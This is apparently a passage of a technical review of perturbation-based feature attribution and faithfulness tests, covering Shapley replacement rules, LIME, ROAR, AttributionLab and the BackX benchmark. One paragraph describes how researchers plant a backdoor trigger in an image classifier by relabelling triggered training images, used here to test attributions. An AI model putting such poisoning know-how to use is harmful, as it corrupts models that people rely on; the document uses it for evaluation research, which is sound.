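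Their example for independent replacement is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a lending website, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each rule. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the ranking from independent replacement than with the one from conditional replacement. This is bound to happen in a linear model, because independent replacement ranks features by how much the output changes when they move to their averages. The example still shows a drawback of conditional replacement for applicants, which is that it gives some credit to features the model ignores, and changing those has no effect.

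To illustrate the case for conditional replacement, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to those that Lasso had left out. A biologist deciding which genes to test next cares about all the plausible candidates, not just the ones that one model selected.

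However, the biologist could also change the model, an option open only to someone who trains it. When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients, independent replacement did about as well. Fitting that model took seconds, while computing the conditional scores took six hours. The two-column dataset shows why this works. With a slight penalty on squared weights, training produces roughly 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, and for that model independent replacement also gives (0.25, 0.25).

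Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received a nonzero score even though it was not an input to the model, and the scores of the other features shrank. They suggest using this effect to check whether a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

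The disagreement continues in the literature and in software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, use independent replacement by default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) also calls the independent rule dominant in recent work. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, calls the conditional rule standard. Readers of a report that gives "SHAP values" therefore need to check which rule it used.

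A third variant draws a value for each removed feature separately, so the removed features no longer match even one another. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes impossible inputs more common, but the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest.

Outsiders seldom have the data that conditional replacement requires, so in practice many of them can use only the independent rule.

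### Outputs that depend on the random seed

An older objection to out-of-distribution queries is that they mix two effects. If the output falls when the analyst removes a word, the word may have mattered, or the altered text may have been unlike anything in training. "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" made this argument when it introduced ROAR, a test that retrains the model on data with features removed.

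Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that the cause of an output change is clear for a single trained model. If the analyst replaces a word, keeps everything else the same, and the output changes, then the replacement caused the change. Asking what the output would have been if the model had been trained on text like the altered input means asking about a different model.

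Hase and colleagues think the real problem is how people interpret attributions. People expect an attribution score to reflect how the model *learned* to treat a feature as evidence, which it does if the training data determined the outputs used to compute the score. On inputs unlike the training data, the outputs depend far more on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of training examples, and on the model's prior, the assumptions built in by its design and settings. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier term for explanations that carry a different kind of information from the one people expect.

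They give the example of BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, the analyst replaces the word with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word and compares the two outputs. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment training data, so those data did not determine the model's output for it, yet every explanation depends on that output. Suppose two models trained with different random seeds give the placeholder a 30% and a 70% probability of being positive. A word that both models rate 60% likely to be positive would then score +0.3 with the first and −0.1 with the second.

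Suppose someone trains a weighted sum w1x1 + w2x2 on the two-column dataset by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Because the columns always match, each step changes both weights by the same amount. Training brings the sum of the weights to 1, but the difference between them keeps its random starting value. If the difference starts at 1, training ends at f, and if it starts at 21, training ends at g. A starting difference of 21 would be unusual, but any difference directly affects the scores from independent replacement.

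The scores 5.5 and −5 are "true to the model" in that they describe g correctly, but they describe a part of g that the data had no influence on. Most users would not guess that from the word "importance".

Hase and colleagues make altered inputs familiar to the model by training on them, which they call counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. They remove words at random because computing a real attribution for every training example would take too long. Across six datasets, this method lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On texts with words removed, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than in normally trained models.

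The choice of replacement rule also mattered much less after this training. Before it, accuracy on altered texts differed by up to 10 points between the placeholder and an all-zero vector. Replacements sampled from a language model gave the lowest accuracy, but that may have little to do with how familiar the text was, because a fluent replacement can also reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual training doesn't completely remove the influence of the seed. It also produces a different model, which has learned to guess labels from fragments of inputs. A developer who plans to publish attributions may find that acceptable. An outsider who can only send queries can't use counterfactual training, because it changes the weights, and usually can't find out whether the provider trained on masked inputs. The outsider could train a separate model on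 masked inputs and explain that one, but Hase and colleagues warn that the results of one method that evaluates explanations this way may not hold for the model that makes the predictions.

Another approach is to correct the outputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes medical images in which hiding unimportant regions pushes a classifier towards "healthy", even while the tumour is still visible. The paper's method, MCal, corrects for this shift. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) likewise argues that a model's probabilities need to be well calibrated on altered inputs before anyone builds explanations from them. These corrections leave more of the original model intact than retraining does, but to measure the shift, an analyst still needs ordinary inputs to compare with the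 masked ones.

### Harmless, harmful and diagnostic cases

Främling takes a more relaxed view of the problem for CIU and distinguishes three cases.

In the harmless case, unrealistic inputs never push the output below the true minimum or above the true maximum. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees usually behave this way because they build their outputs from values seen in training. In the harmful case, the output goes outside these limits, and the analyst needs another way of sampling, such as using only inputs close to training examples. In the diagnostic case, going outside the limits takes CI or CU outside the range from 0 to 1, so the analyst knows to discard the samples responsible or correct the model. Främling leaves methods for the harmful and diagnostic cases to future research.

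The CIs of 11 and 10 for g are an example of the diagnostic case, but they appear only because the analyst divided by the range of outputs in the training data. If the analyst had used the range over all four possible inputs, −10 to 11, the CIs would have been a normal-looking 0.52 and 0.48. The check also can't work for a classifier that returns probabilities, because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

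Sampling impossible inputs can produce misleading explanations even when the model's output stays in range. The models f and h both stay between 0 and 1 on every input, and they agree on every real one, yet the CIs are 1 and 0 for f, and 0 and 1 for h. Staying in range rules out absurd scores, but it doesn't show that a model's response to an impossible input is evidence of how it responds to real ones. The outlier detector in Frye and colleagues' experiment was also built from trees, and independent replacement still produced wrong explanations of it.

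### Discounting unrealistic samples

The analyst could give unrealistic sampled inputs less weight. In LIME, for example, the analyst would multiply each query's kernel weight by a score for how closely the query resembles the data.

Giving unrealistic inputs less weight does not help in the two-column example. Four inputs are possible, and two of them are unrealistic. If the analyst gives those two any positive weight, however small, the surrogate still returns coefficients of 11 and −10, because it can fit g perfectly. If the weight is zero, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) remain, and the analyst can tell that the two coefficients add up to 1 but not how to divide that total between them. When two features never vary separately in real data, realistic queries contain no information about which one the model uses.

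Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, built a version for images. They train a second network on the original dataset and use it to measure how similar a perturbed image is to the nearest class. From this they calculate an inlier score:

s = (similarity of the perturbed image − similarity of an all-grey image) / (similarity of the original − similarity of an all-grey image)

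They clip s to the range 0 to 1, so the original image scores 1 and a grey one scores 0. They then multiply the classifier's probability for each perturbed image by s, and run RISE, occlusion or LIME on the products. They multiply because the probability that an image is real and shows a dog is the probability that it is real times the probability that it shows a dog if it is real.

Multiplying the output by an inlier score is different from giving a query less weight, and it can assign importance to a region even when covering that region doesn't change the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 both before and after the analyst covers a patch of grass. Ordinary occlusion gives the grass a score of zero. If the covered image has an inlier score of 0.5, the adjusted method gives the grass a score of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

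The results were mixed. The usual deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and averages the probability that remains, so a lower value is better. With the classifier ResNet50, the adjusted version of RISE lowered this value from 0.116 to 0.113 on ImageNet photographs but raised it from 0.187 to 0.212 on another dataset, Pascal VOC. The adjusted version did better on both datasets when Qiu and colleagues also multiplied the test's probabilities by the inlier score, but that test shares the method's assumptions. In a user study, 39 people preferred the adjusted maps on every measure, including trust and understanding, but their preference doesn't show whether the maps describe the classifier more accurately.

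Some of the improvement may come from the second network. Qiu and colleagues found that for about 7% of images, RISE returned almost the same map whatever the picture showed, because the classifier's probability hardly changed from one mask to the next. The adjusted method gave sensible-looking maps for these images. But if the classifier's probabilities are nearly constant, the products vary almost entirely because of the inlier scores, so the maps mostly show which parts of the image raise the second network's score.

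That network also has to be trained on the original dataset, which took 68 minutes for Pascal VOC and 144 hours for ImageNet on four graphics processors.

### Generating realistic samples

An analyst can use a generative model to avoid producing unrealistic inputs, instead of discounting them. Earlier methods generated new content only for the removed regions. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026; presented at xAI 2025) changes the whole image at once. If hair colour depends on twenty superpixels, random masking will almost never remove exactly those twenty, but a generative model can change all the hair together.

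POMELO keeps most of LIME's procedure but replaces the masked copies with 800 generated variations of the image. Every region changes a little in every variation, so a mask of ones and zeros no longer works. The surrogate's input for region i is instead

rᵢ = 1 − (pixel change in region i) / (largest possible change in region i)

which is 1 for an untouched region and falls towards 0 as the region changes more.

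Ademi and colleagues tried two main samplers. The flow sampler uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of random-looking numbers and can convert the list back exactly. The sampler moves those numbers towards a random list, on average halfway, and turns the result back into an image. The diffusion sampler adds noise to the image in a way that it could reverse exactly, then removes the noise with some randomness, which produces a slightly different image.

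A good sampler produces images that resemble real ones (alignment), lead to different outputs from the classifier (diversity) and stay close to the original (locality). Improving one of these properties can worsen another. A sampler that always returned the original image would have perfect alignment and locality, but would reveal nothing about the classifier. Getting the classifier to change its output often requires a large change to the image, which reduces locality. Ademi and colleagues chose the balance by trying different settings and inspecting the images, so the analyst now has to use judgement to set up the sampler instead of to choose the kernel width.

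POMELO was tested on a classifier that sorts celebrity portraits into five groups by hair, such as blond, brown or bald. Alignment was measured by how far the images lay from the training portraits in a network's internal representation.

| Images | Distance from training portraits |
| --- | --- |
| Flow sampler | 398 |
| Real portraits not used in training | 413 |
| Diffusion sampler | 415 |
| Removed regions filled by a diffusion model | 418 |
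| Removed regions filled with their average colour | 423 |
| Removed regions blurred | 496 |
| Removed regions greyed out | 611 |
| Unrelated photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset | 640 |
| Removed regions blacked out | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a portrait with blacked-out patches resembles an unaltered portrait less than a photograph from an unrelated dataset does. Blacking out patches also pushed the classifier towards the answer "black hair", so the scores partly reflected the colour of the patches. Filling regions with their average colour is much simpler than using a generative model and almost as realistic, but a patch of blond hair stays blond, which probably explains why this method gave little diversity.

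The maps from the generative samplers, especially the flow sampler, overlapped more with regions that people had outlined as hair. Ademi and colleagues point out that this overlap measures agreement with people, not with the classifier. They also removed pixels in order of importance to see how quickly the prediction failed, but each method did best when the test filled the gaps the same way the method did, so they drew no firm conclusion. Generating 1,000 images took about 2 seconds with the ordinary methods, 5 with the flow sampler and 35 with the diffusion sampler.

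Realistic sampling has the same drawback as conditional replacement. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the sampler would always change hair and eyes together, and POMELO would highlight both, even if the classifier used only the hair. Ademi and colleagues accept this and say that the method explains the model and the data distribution together. They see it as a way to find misleading correlations in the data. But it is a limitation for someone who wants to know what the classifier itself uses.

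The samplers also have to learn from the classifier's training data or a similar dataset. An outsider can easily find portraits, but seldom loan applications like a particular bank's. A generator trained on the wrong population can produce convincing inputs with the wrong correlations, and even small errors in those correlations can change the explanation a lot. Suppose x1 and x2 always match in g's training data, but differ in 10% of the rows the outsider has. Conditional replacement then gives g Shapley values of (1.3, −0.8) at (1, 1), instead of (0.25, 0.25).

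## How faithfulness is tested

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. Most people would accept a map that highlights the hair in a portrait as a good explanation of the answer "blond", whether or not the classifier used the hair. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge may rely on reasons the model never used.

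People can't test faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need an explanation. Human labels don't help either, because they record what the model *should* use. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) applies this to medical scans. An explanation map that overlaps more with a tumour locates it better, but the classifier may still rely on something else in the scan.

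If an explanation helps users make better decisions, that isn't evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

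### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Most tests of faithfulness therefore compare the attribution with the model's own outputs. If the top-ranked words matter, the model should stay confident when it sees only those words, and lose confidence when they are missing. For the top k words, the two standard measures are

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k words)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(everything except the top k words)

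where f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. Lower sufficiency is better, and higher comprehensiveness is better. In the table, an analyst applies both to a review that a classifier calls positive.

| Text sent to the classifier | Probability of "positive" | Fall from 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole review | 0.90 | |
| Only the top words | 0.70 | 0.20 (sufficiency) |
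| Everything except the top words | 0.40 | 0.50 (comprehensiveness) |
| Everything except as many random words | 0.55 | 0.35 (random control) |

Comprehensiveness needs a control in which random words are removed, because removing any words makes a text harder to classify and less like the training data. If comprehensiveness is 0.50 and removing random words causes a fall of 0.35, only the remaining 0.15 is due to the choice of words. The control should be an average over many random sets, each containing as much text as the set chosen using the attribution. The 2026 paper *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* makes a similar adjustment for language models, as its title suggests.

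The result also depends on k. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) uses the usual solution of averaging the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

The two measures can disagree completely when words are redundant, as in the OR example. If "superb" and "excellent" are each enough to make a review positive, "superb" alone gets the best possible sufficiency score, zero, and the worst possible comprehensiveness score, also zero. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind assume each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they don't endorse.

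### Deletion, insertion and correlation

Deletion and insertion curves apply the same idea one feature at a time. For deletion, the analyst removes features from the highest score to the lowest, queries the model after each removal, and plots the output against the share of features removed. For insertion, the analyst starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. If d₀, d₁, …, dₙ are the outputs along either curve for n features, the area under it is

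area = (1/n) · Σ (dⱼ₋₁ + dⱼ)/2, for j = 1 to n

A good ranking makes the output fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a smaller area under the deletion curve and a larger area under the insertion curve are better. After k features are deleted, the height of the deletion curve is f(x) minus the comprehensiveness of the top k features. After k features are inserted, the height of the insertion curve is f(x) minus their sufficiency. Each area therefore averages over all values of k, including the many where almost none of the input is present.

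These curves use only the order of the scores. To test their sizes, an analyst can remove many random sets of features and calculate

correlation between (sum of the scores in the set) and (fall in output when the set is removed)

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a standard definition of fidelity, another name for faithfulness. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the Faithfulness Estimate, which also compares scores with changes in the prediction and ranges from −1 to 1.

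A classifier that returns only labels needs a coarser test. The Minimal Deletion Set metric, one of several in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), measures the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. If removing three words changes the label under one ranking and it takes eight under another, the first ranking is better by this test.

### How the replacement rule picks the winner

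All these tests remove features, so the analyst has to choose a replacement rule for the test as well as for the attribution. If both use the same rule, the test is partly circular.

The running example, y = (√x1 + x2²)/2 at the point (0.1, 0.2), shows this. With zero as the replacement, the Shapley values were 0.158 for x1 and 0.02 for x2, so x1 ranks first. With random draws as the replacement, they were −0.175 and −0.147, so x2 ranks first because it lowers the output less. The table gives the deletion area for each order, and a lower area is better.

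| Feature removed first | Test replaces with zero | Test replaces with random draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 0.055 | 0.346 |
| x2 | 0.124 | 0.332 |

Each set of Shapley values scores better than the other on the test that uses its own replacement rule. Both sets were calculated correctly, and both explain the same model.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for all linear models. If the test replaces features with zero, RISE, occlusion and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score. If it adds uniform noise instead, the methods that score best are Saliency, which uses the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

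In a linear model, setting an input to zero measures its slope times its value, while adding noise measures only its slope. For f = 2x1 + x2 at the point (1, 5), setting x1 to zero changes the output by 2, and setting x2 to zero changes it by 5. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1 on average for x1 and by 0.5 for x2, whatever their current values.

Picard and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using one classifier, and repeated the test with different replacement rules, including noise, fixed colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much between rules that a researcher could choose a rule to make a favoured method win.

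Insertion rankings changed much less, but that alone is not a good reason to prefer insertion. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to it. Insertion therefore mostly measures how quickly a method brings the image back to something the classifier recognises. For most of the replacement rules, the classifier also made a confident prediction even when no original pixels were left.

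Picard and colleagues looked for a rule that removes information without producing strange images. They found that existing rules trade one goal against the other. Their own rule generates an image for which all the activations in the last layer before the output are zero. This improves the trade-off, but it requires access to the network's internals, which an outsider doesn't have.

Some tests are even closer to the methods they assess. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, object that tests which remove features in ranked order work so much like LIME that they measure similarity to LIME instead of faithfulness. A similar overlap between test and method left POMELO's removal tests inconclusive. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* goes further by optimising attributions directly for the insertion and deletion areas. The replacement rule affects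 the scores, so the paper evaluates on 1,000 images with two rules. Using two rules is a sensible minimum for any comparison, although both can still share a bias.

### Searching for the best score

An analyst can score well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness without an attribution method, by querying the model with different sets of words and keeping the set that scores best. Hase and colleagues used this search to find out how much established methods add.

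Each method had the same budget, typically 1,000 passes through the model per explanation, counting forward and backward passes together. The models were versions of BERT trained on six text datasets, with ten random seeds for each dataset and 500 test texts. Random search draws sets of the permitted size and keeps the best one. Parallel Local Search, introduced in the same paper, starts ten separate searches from random sets. Each search repeatedly tries a neighbouring set it hasn't tested yet and moves there only if the score improves.

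The table gives results in percentage points for normally trained models on the five datasets in their main comparison.

| Dataset | Sufficiency (lower is better): LIME / random / local search | Comprehensiveness (higher is better): LIME / random / local search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 20.0 / −1.5 / −1.7 | 82.2 / 87.4 / 88.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 2.2 / −0.6 / −1.2 | 52.0 / 55.8 / 72.8 |
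| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −16.1 / −17.1 / −20.8 | 47.6 / 42.8 / 56.3 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | −0.2 / −1.5 / −2.0 | 33.9 / 32.5 / 37.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −5.2 / −7.4 / −10.2 | 39.8 / 35.3 / 40.0 |

A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with a few words than with the whole text. Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Across these models and others trained on texts with missing words, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. But LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in most comparisons. Integrated Gradients and Anchors did much worse than random search.

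Random search and Parallel Local Search optimise the score used in the test, while LIME estimates an effect for every word and then has to turn those estimates into a set of words. If a hundred sets produce nearly the same probability, random search picks among them largely by chance, and a second run may return different words. These results therefore don't show that random search explains BERT better than LIME does. But a good sufficiency score isn't evidence for LIME when random guessing with the same number of queries scores better.

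Some of what a search finds may also be odd model behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. When Hase and colleagues used models trained on texts with missing words, random search's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6, and its sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. They interpret this to mean that normally trained models are easier to push to extreme confidence with text fragments unlike anything in training. A model can therefore seem easier to explain because it responds less sensibly to fragments.

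### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is an attempt to separate the loss of information from the effect of strange inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the following procedure for images:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
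3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

If an attribution finds the informative pixels, removing them should sharply reduce accuracy. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and an edge-detection filter. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image datasets and trained five networks for each setting, 1,350 in total.

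Removing pixels at random supported the case for retraining. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

Three attribution methods that use the network's internals, Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy gradient maps, did worse than a single gradient map. Two related methods, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

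ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution explains, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. But if accuracy holds up, the original model may still have depended on a removed feature, because the retrained model can switch to a near-copy of it, as with leave-one-covariate-out.

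A test on artificial data by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the objection, perhaps more clearly than they intended. They generated 16 features that all contain the same random noise, and four of them also contain a weak signal about the label. They then removed features in the order of the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 without a signal first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12 without retraining the model, but when they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until they started removing the other four.

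The ROAR paper concludes that the test without retraining wrongly gave a bad ranking a good score. But a least-squares model trained on all 16 features can use the 12 to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four, so removing the 12 does damage that model. ROAR correctly found that the 12 carry no information about the label, but the model still depends on them, as the test without retraining showed.

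ROAR also favours smoother maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For one group of methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The paper's own method did worse than two methods with smoother maps, but caught up when its maps were smoothed too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a variant without retraining. This is probably because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but can't guess the contents of a large hole.

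The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the pixels removed from every picture of a dog form the shape of a dog, the retrained network can learn to recognise the outline, and accuracy may stay high even though the attribution was right.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used 120 training runs to test eight methods on CIFAR-10, and didn't repeat the test on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation. Another limit is that ROAR gives one result for a whole set of explanations, so it can't show whether the explanation given to a particular loan applicant is faithful.

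### Models with a known answer

Researchers could avoid these problems if they knew what the model used. They can make a dataset with a known rule, train a network on it, and check whether attributions recover the rule. But the network may learn a different rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images where objects in the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an attribution that correctly ignored the centre would have failed the test.

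Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and finds the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. It detects each target colour, counts its pixels, and turns the counts into probabilities. Every pixel in a patch affects the output, and pixels of the same colour affect it equally, so the correct attribution is known exactly.

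They also built a version with an "unseen data effect", which imitates a trained network's unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. When a pixel has a colour outside the designed set, extra channels switch on and disturb the counts through random connections. They then ranked attribution methods by how well their scores matched the known answer, and compared that ranking with the ones from three removal tests. One of these, Sensitivity-N, is a correlation test like the one described earlier.

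| Test | Rank correlation with the true ranking, without the effect | With the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When unfamiliar colours affected the results, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. This fits Picard and colleagues' later finding that most of the insertion score comes from unfamiliar images. Even without that effect, the insertion ranking agreed only moderately with the true one. The correlation test did best in both cases, which is a reason to prefer it, but results from one family of artificial networks aren't conclusive.

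The attribution methods were also sensitive to their settings. Zhang and colleagues combined precision (how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area it covers) into one score, and set the pass mark at 0.5. LIME passed with two ways of dividing the image into superpixels and failed with a third. Occlusion passed when it replaced pixels with the true background, a very dark grey, but failed when it used pure black, a difference people would hardly notice.

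A method that fails on such a simple network is hard to trust on a complicated one. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because hand-built networks differ from trained ones in many ways. Zhang and colleagues tested only image-style networks and left transformers, the design behind current language models, to later work.

Backdoors give researchers a trained network for which they partly know the correct explanation. To plant one, a researcher adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network then classifies ordinary images normally but gives the chosen class whenever the trigger is present. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called BackX based on this idea.

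To test an attribution, they take an image with the trigger and replace its top-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean version:

repaired image = triggered image × (1 − mask) + clean image × mask

The mask here is 1 for the top-ranked pixels. If the attribution found the trigger, the network should return to the original class. Yang and colleagues measure how often the backdoor still works after the repair, how far the probabilities of the two classes recover, and what share of the trigger the top-ranked pixels cover. If the trigger has 100 pixels and 80 of them are top-ranked, that share is 0.8.

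This repair gets around the replacement problem by taking the new pixels from a real version of the same image, so the result always lies between two images that the network handles predictably. The network also stays the same throughout the test, unlike in ROAR. Yang and colleagues score benchmarks on four criteria, including whether the model and the distribution of inputs stay unchanged. They give BackX 3.5 out of 4 and no earlier benchmark more than 3, but they chose the criteria themselves.

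The known answer covers only the trigger, so BackX gives little evidence of how well a method explains ordinary predictions, which usually depend on a combination of many weaker features. The network may also have learned to recognise only a corner of the trigger, in which case a faithful attribution would score low for coverage. Zhang and colleagues set weights by hand because of this same problem. All nine attribution methods that Yang and colleagues compared use the network's internals, so their results don't show how well LIME, RISE or sampled Shapley values find a trigger.

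### Similar inputs, similar explanations

Some tests compare explanations with each other instead of removing parts of the input. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to the assumption that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If so, the explanations for those outputs should also be similar.

Zaman and Belinkov used translations as the similar inputs. They trained multilingual language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then computed attributions for English examples and their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. Software matched the words across languages, and the test score was the average rank correlation between the attributions of matching words. Translations are ordinary sentences, so the test doesn't require running the model on text with words removed.

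The query-based methods scored poorly, with Shapley sampling at 0.23, occlusion at 0.15 and LIME at 0.04. The best method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, scored 0.72. But that method produces a list of numbers for each word, and the 0.72 comes from combining them in a way that discards their signs. When Zaman and Belinkov averaged them with their signs, the score was 0.06. Much of the gap may therefore arise because the three query-based methods keep the signs, which separate words that support the output from words that oppose it. Random sampling noise would also lower LIME's correlation.

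An explanation may be consistent and still be wrong. A method that always gave the longest word the highest score would probably do well on translations without querying the model. The test is therefore more useful for detecting unreliable methods than for confirming faithful ones.

For images, researchers usually make similar inputs by adding a little noise. Kiourti and colleagues show that the model may not treat these noisy copies as similar. In one of their examples, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused the classifier to misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. If the output changes, a faithful explanation should change with it, so a test that counts this change as instability penalises the explanation for the model's behaviour. Kiourti and colleagues train a generator to produce copies that keep the output close to the original. An outsider could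 more simply make many noisy copies and keep only those with nearly the same output.

### Tests that need only queries

The table shows what each test requires. The query counts are for one 20-word text, using a fixed replacement rule and a model that always returns the same probability for the same input.

| Test | Access needed | Approximate queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness at five levels | Queries | 11 |
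| Random control for comprehensiveness, 20 sets per level | Queries | 100 more |
| Deletion and insertion curves | Queries | 40 |
| Correlation test with 100 random sets | Queries | 101 |
| Fewest ranked words removed to flip the label | Queries, labels are enough | Up to 21 |
| Comparison with a translation | Queries to a multilingual model | A second attribution |
| Comparison with random search | Queries | About 1,000 |
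| ROAR | Training data and many training runs | Not applicable |
| Checking that attributions change when the weights are randomised | Weights | Not applicable |
| AttributionLab and BackX | A model that the tester builds or trains | Not applicable |

Known-answer tests are still useful to an outsider, who can try an attribution method on a small model with a known answer before using it on someone else's model. But passing such a test doesn't show that the method's scores are accurate for the particular model and input the outsider wants to explain.

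For that purpose, the correlation test with a random control is probably the most useful for the effort it takes, and the analyst should repeat it with a replacement rule that the attribution didn't use. If the result holds under both rules, it is less likely to come from the attribution and the test sharing a rule. If it holds under only one, the analyst can still report the attribution as an answer to a narrower question specific to that rule, such as what happens when words are missing.

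Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies the model. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. Query-based tests suit this well because they give a separate result for each explanation. For example, an analyst who explains 500 loan decisions could withhold every explanation for which removing the top features lowers the output no more than removing randomly chosen ones.

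## Disagreement between methods and what attributions can predict

Two attributions of the same loan decision can both pass a faithfulness test and still rank the features differently. Sometimes one of them is badly estimated, but two exact attributions can also disagree because they measure different things. The scores for the running example, y = (√x1 + x2²)/2 at the point (0.1, 0.2), contain no sampling error.

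| Score | x1 | x2 | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow linear fit | 0.79 | 0.20 | How fast does the output rise if this input rises slightly? |
| Wide linear fit | 0.40 | 0.50 | How fast does the output rise with this input, on average over the whole square? |
| Shapley value, random replacement | −0.175 | −0.147 | How much of the gap between this output and the average output is due to this input's value? |
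| CI | 0.5 | 0.5 | How far can this input move the output by itself? |
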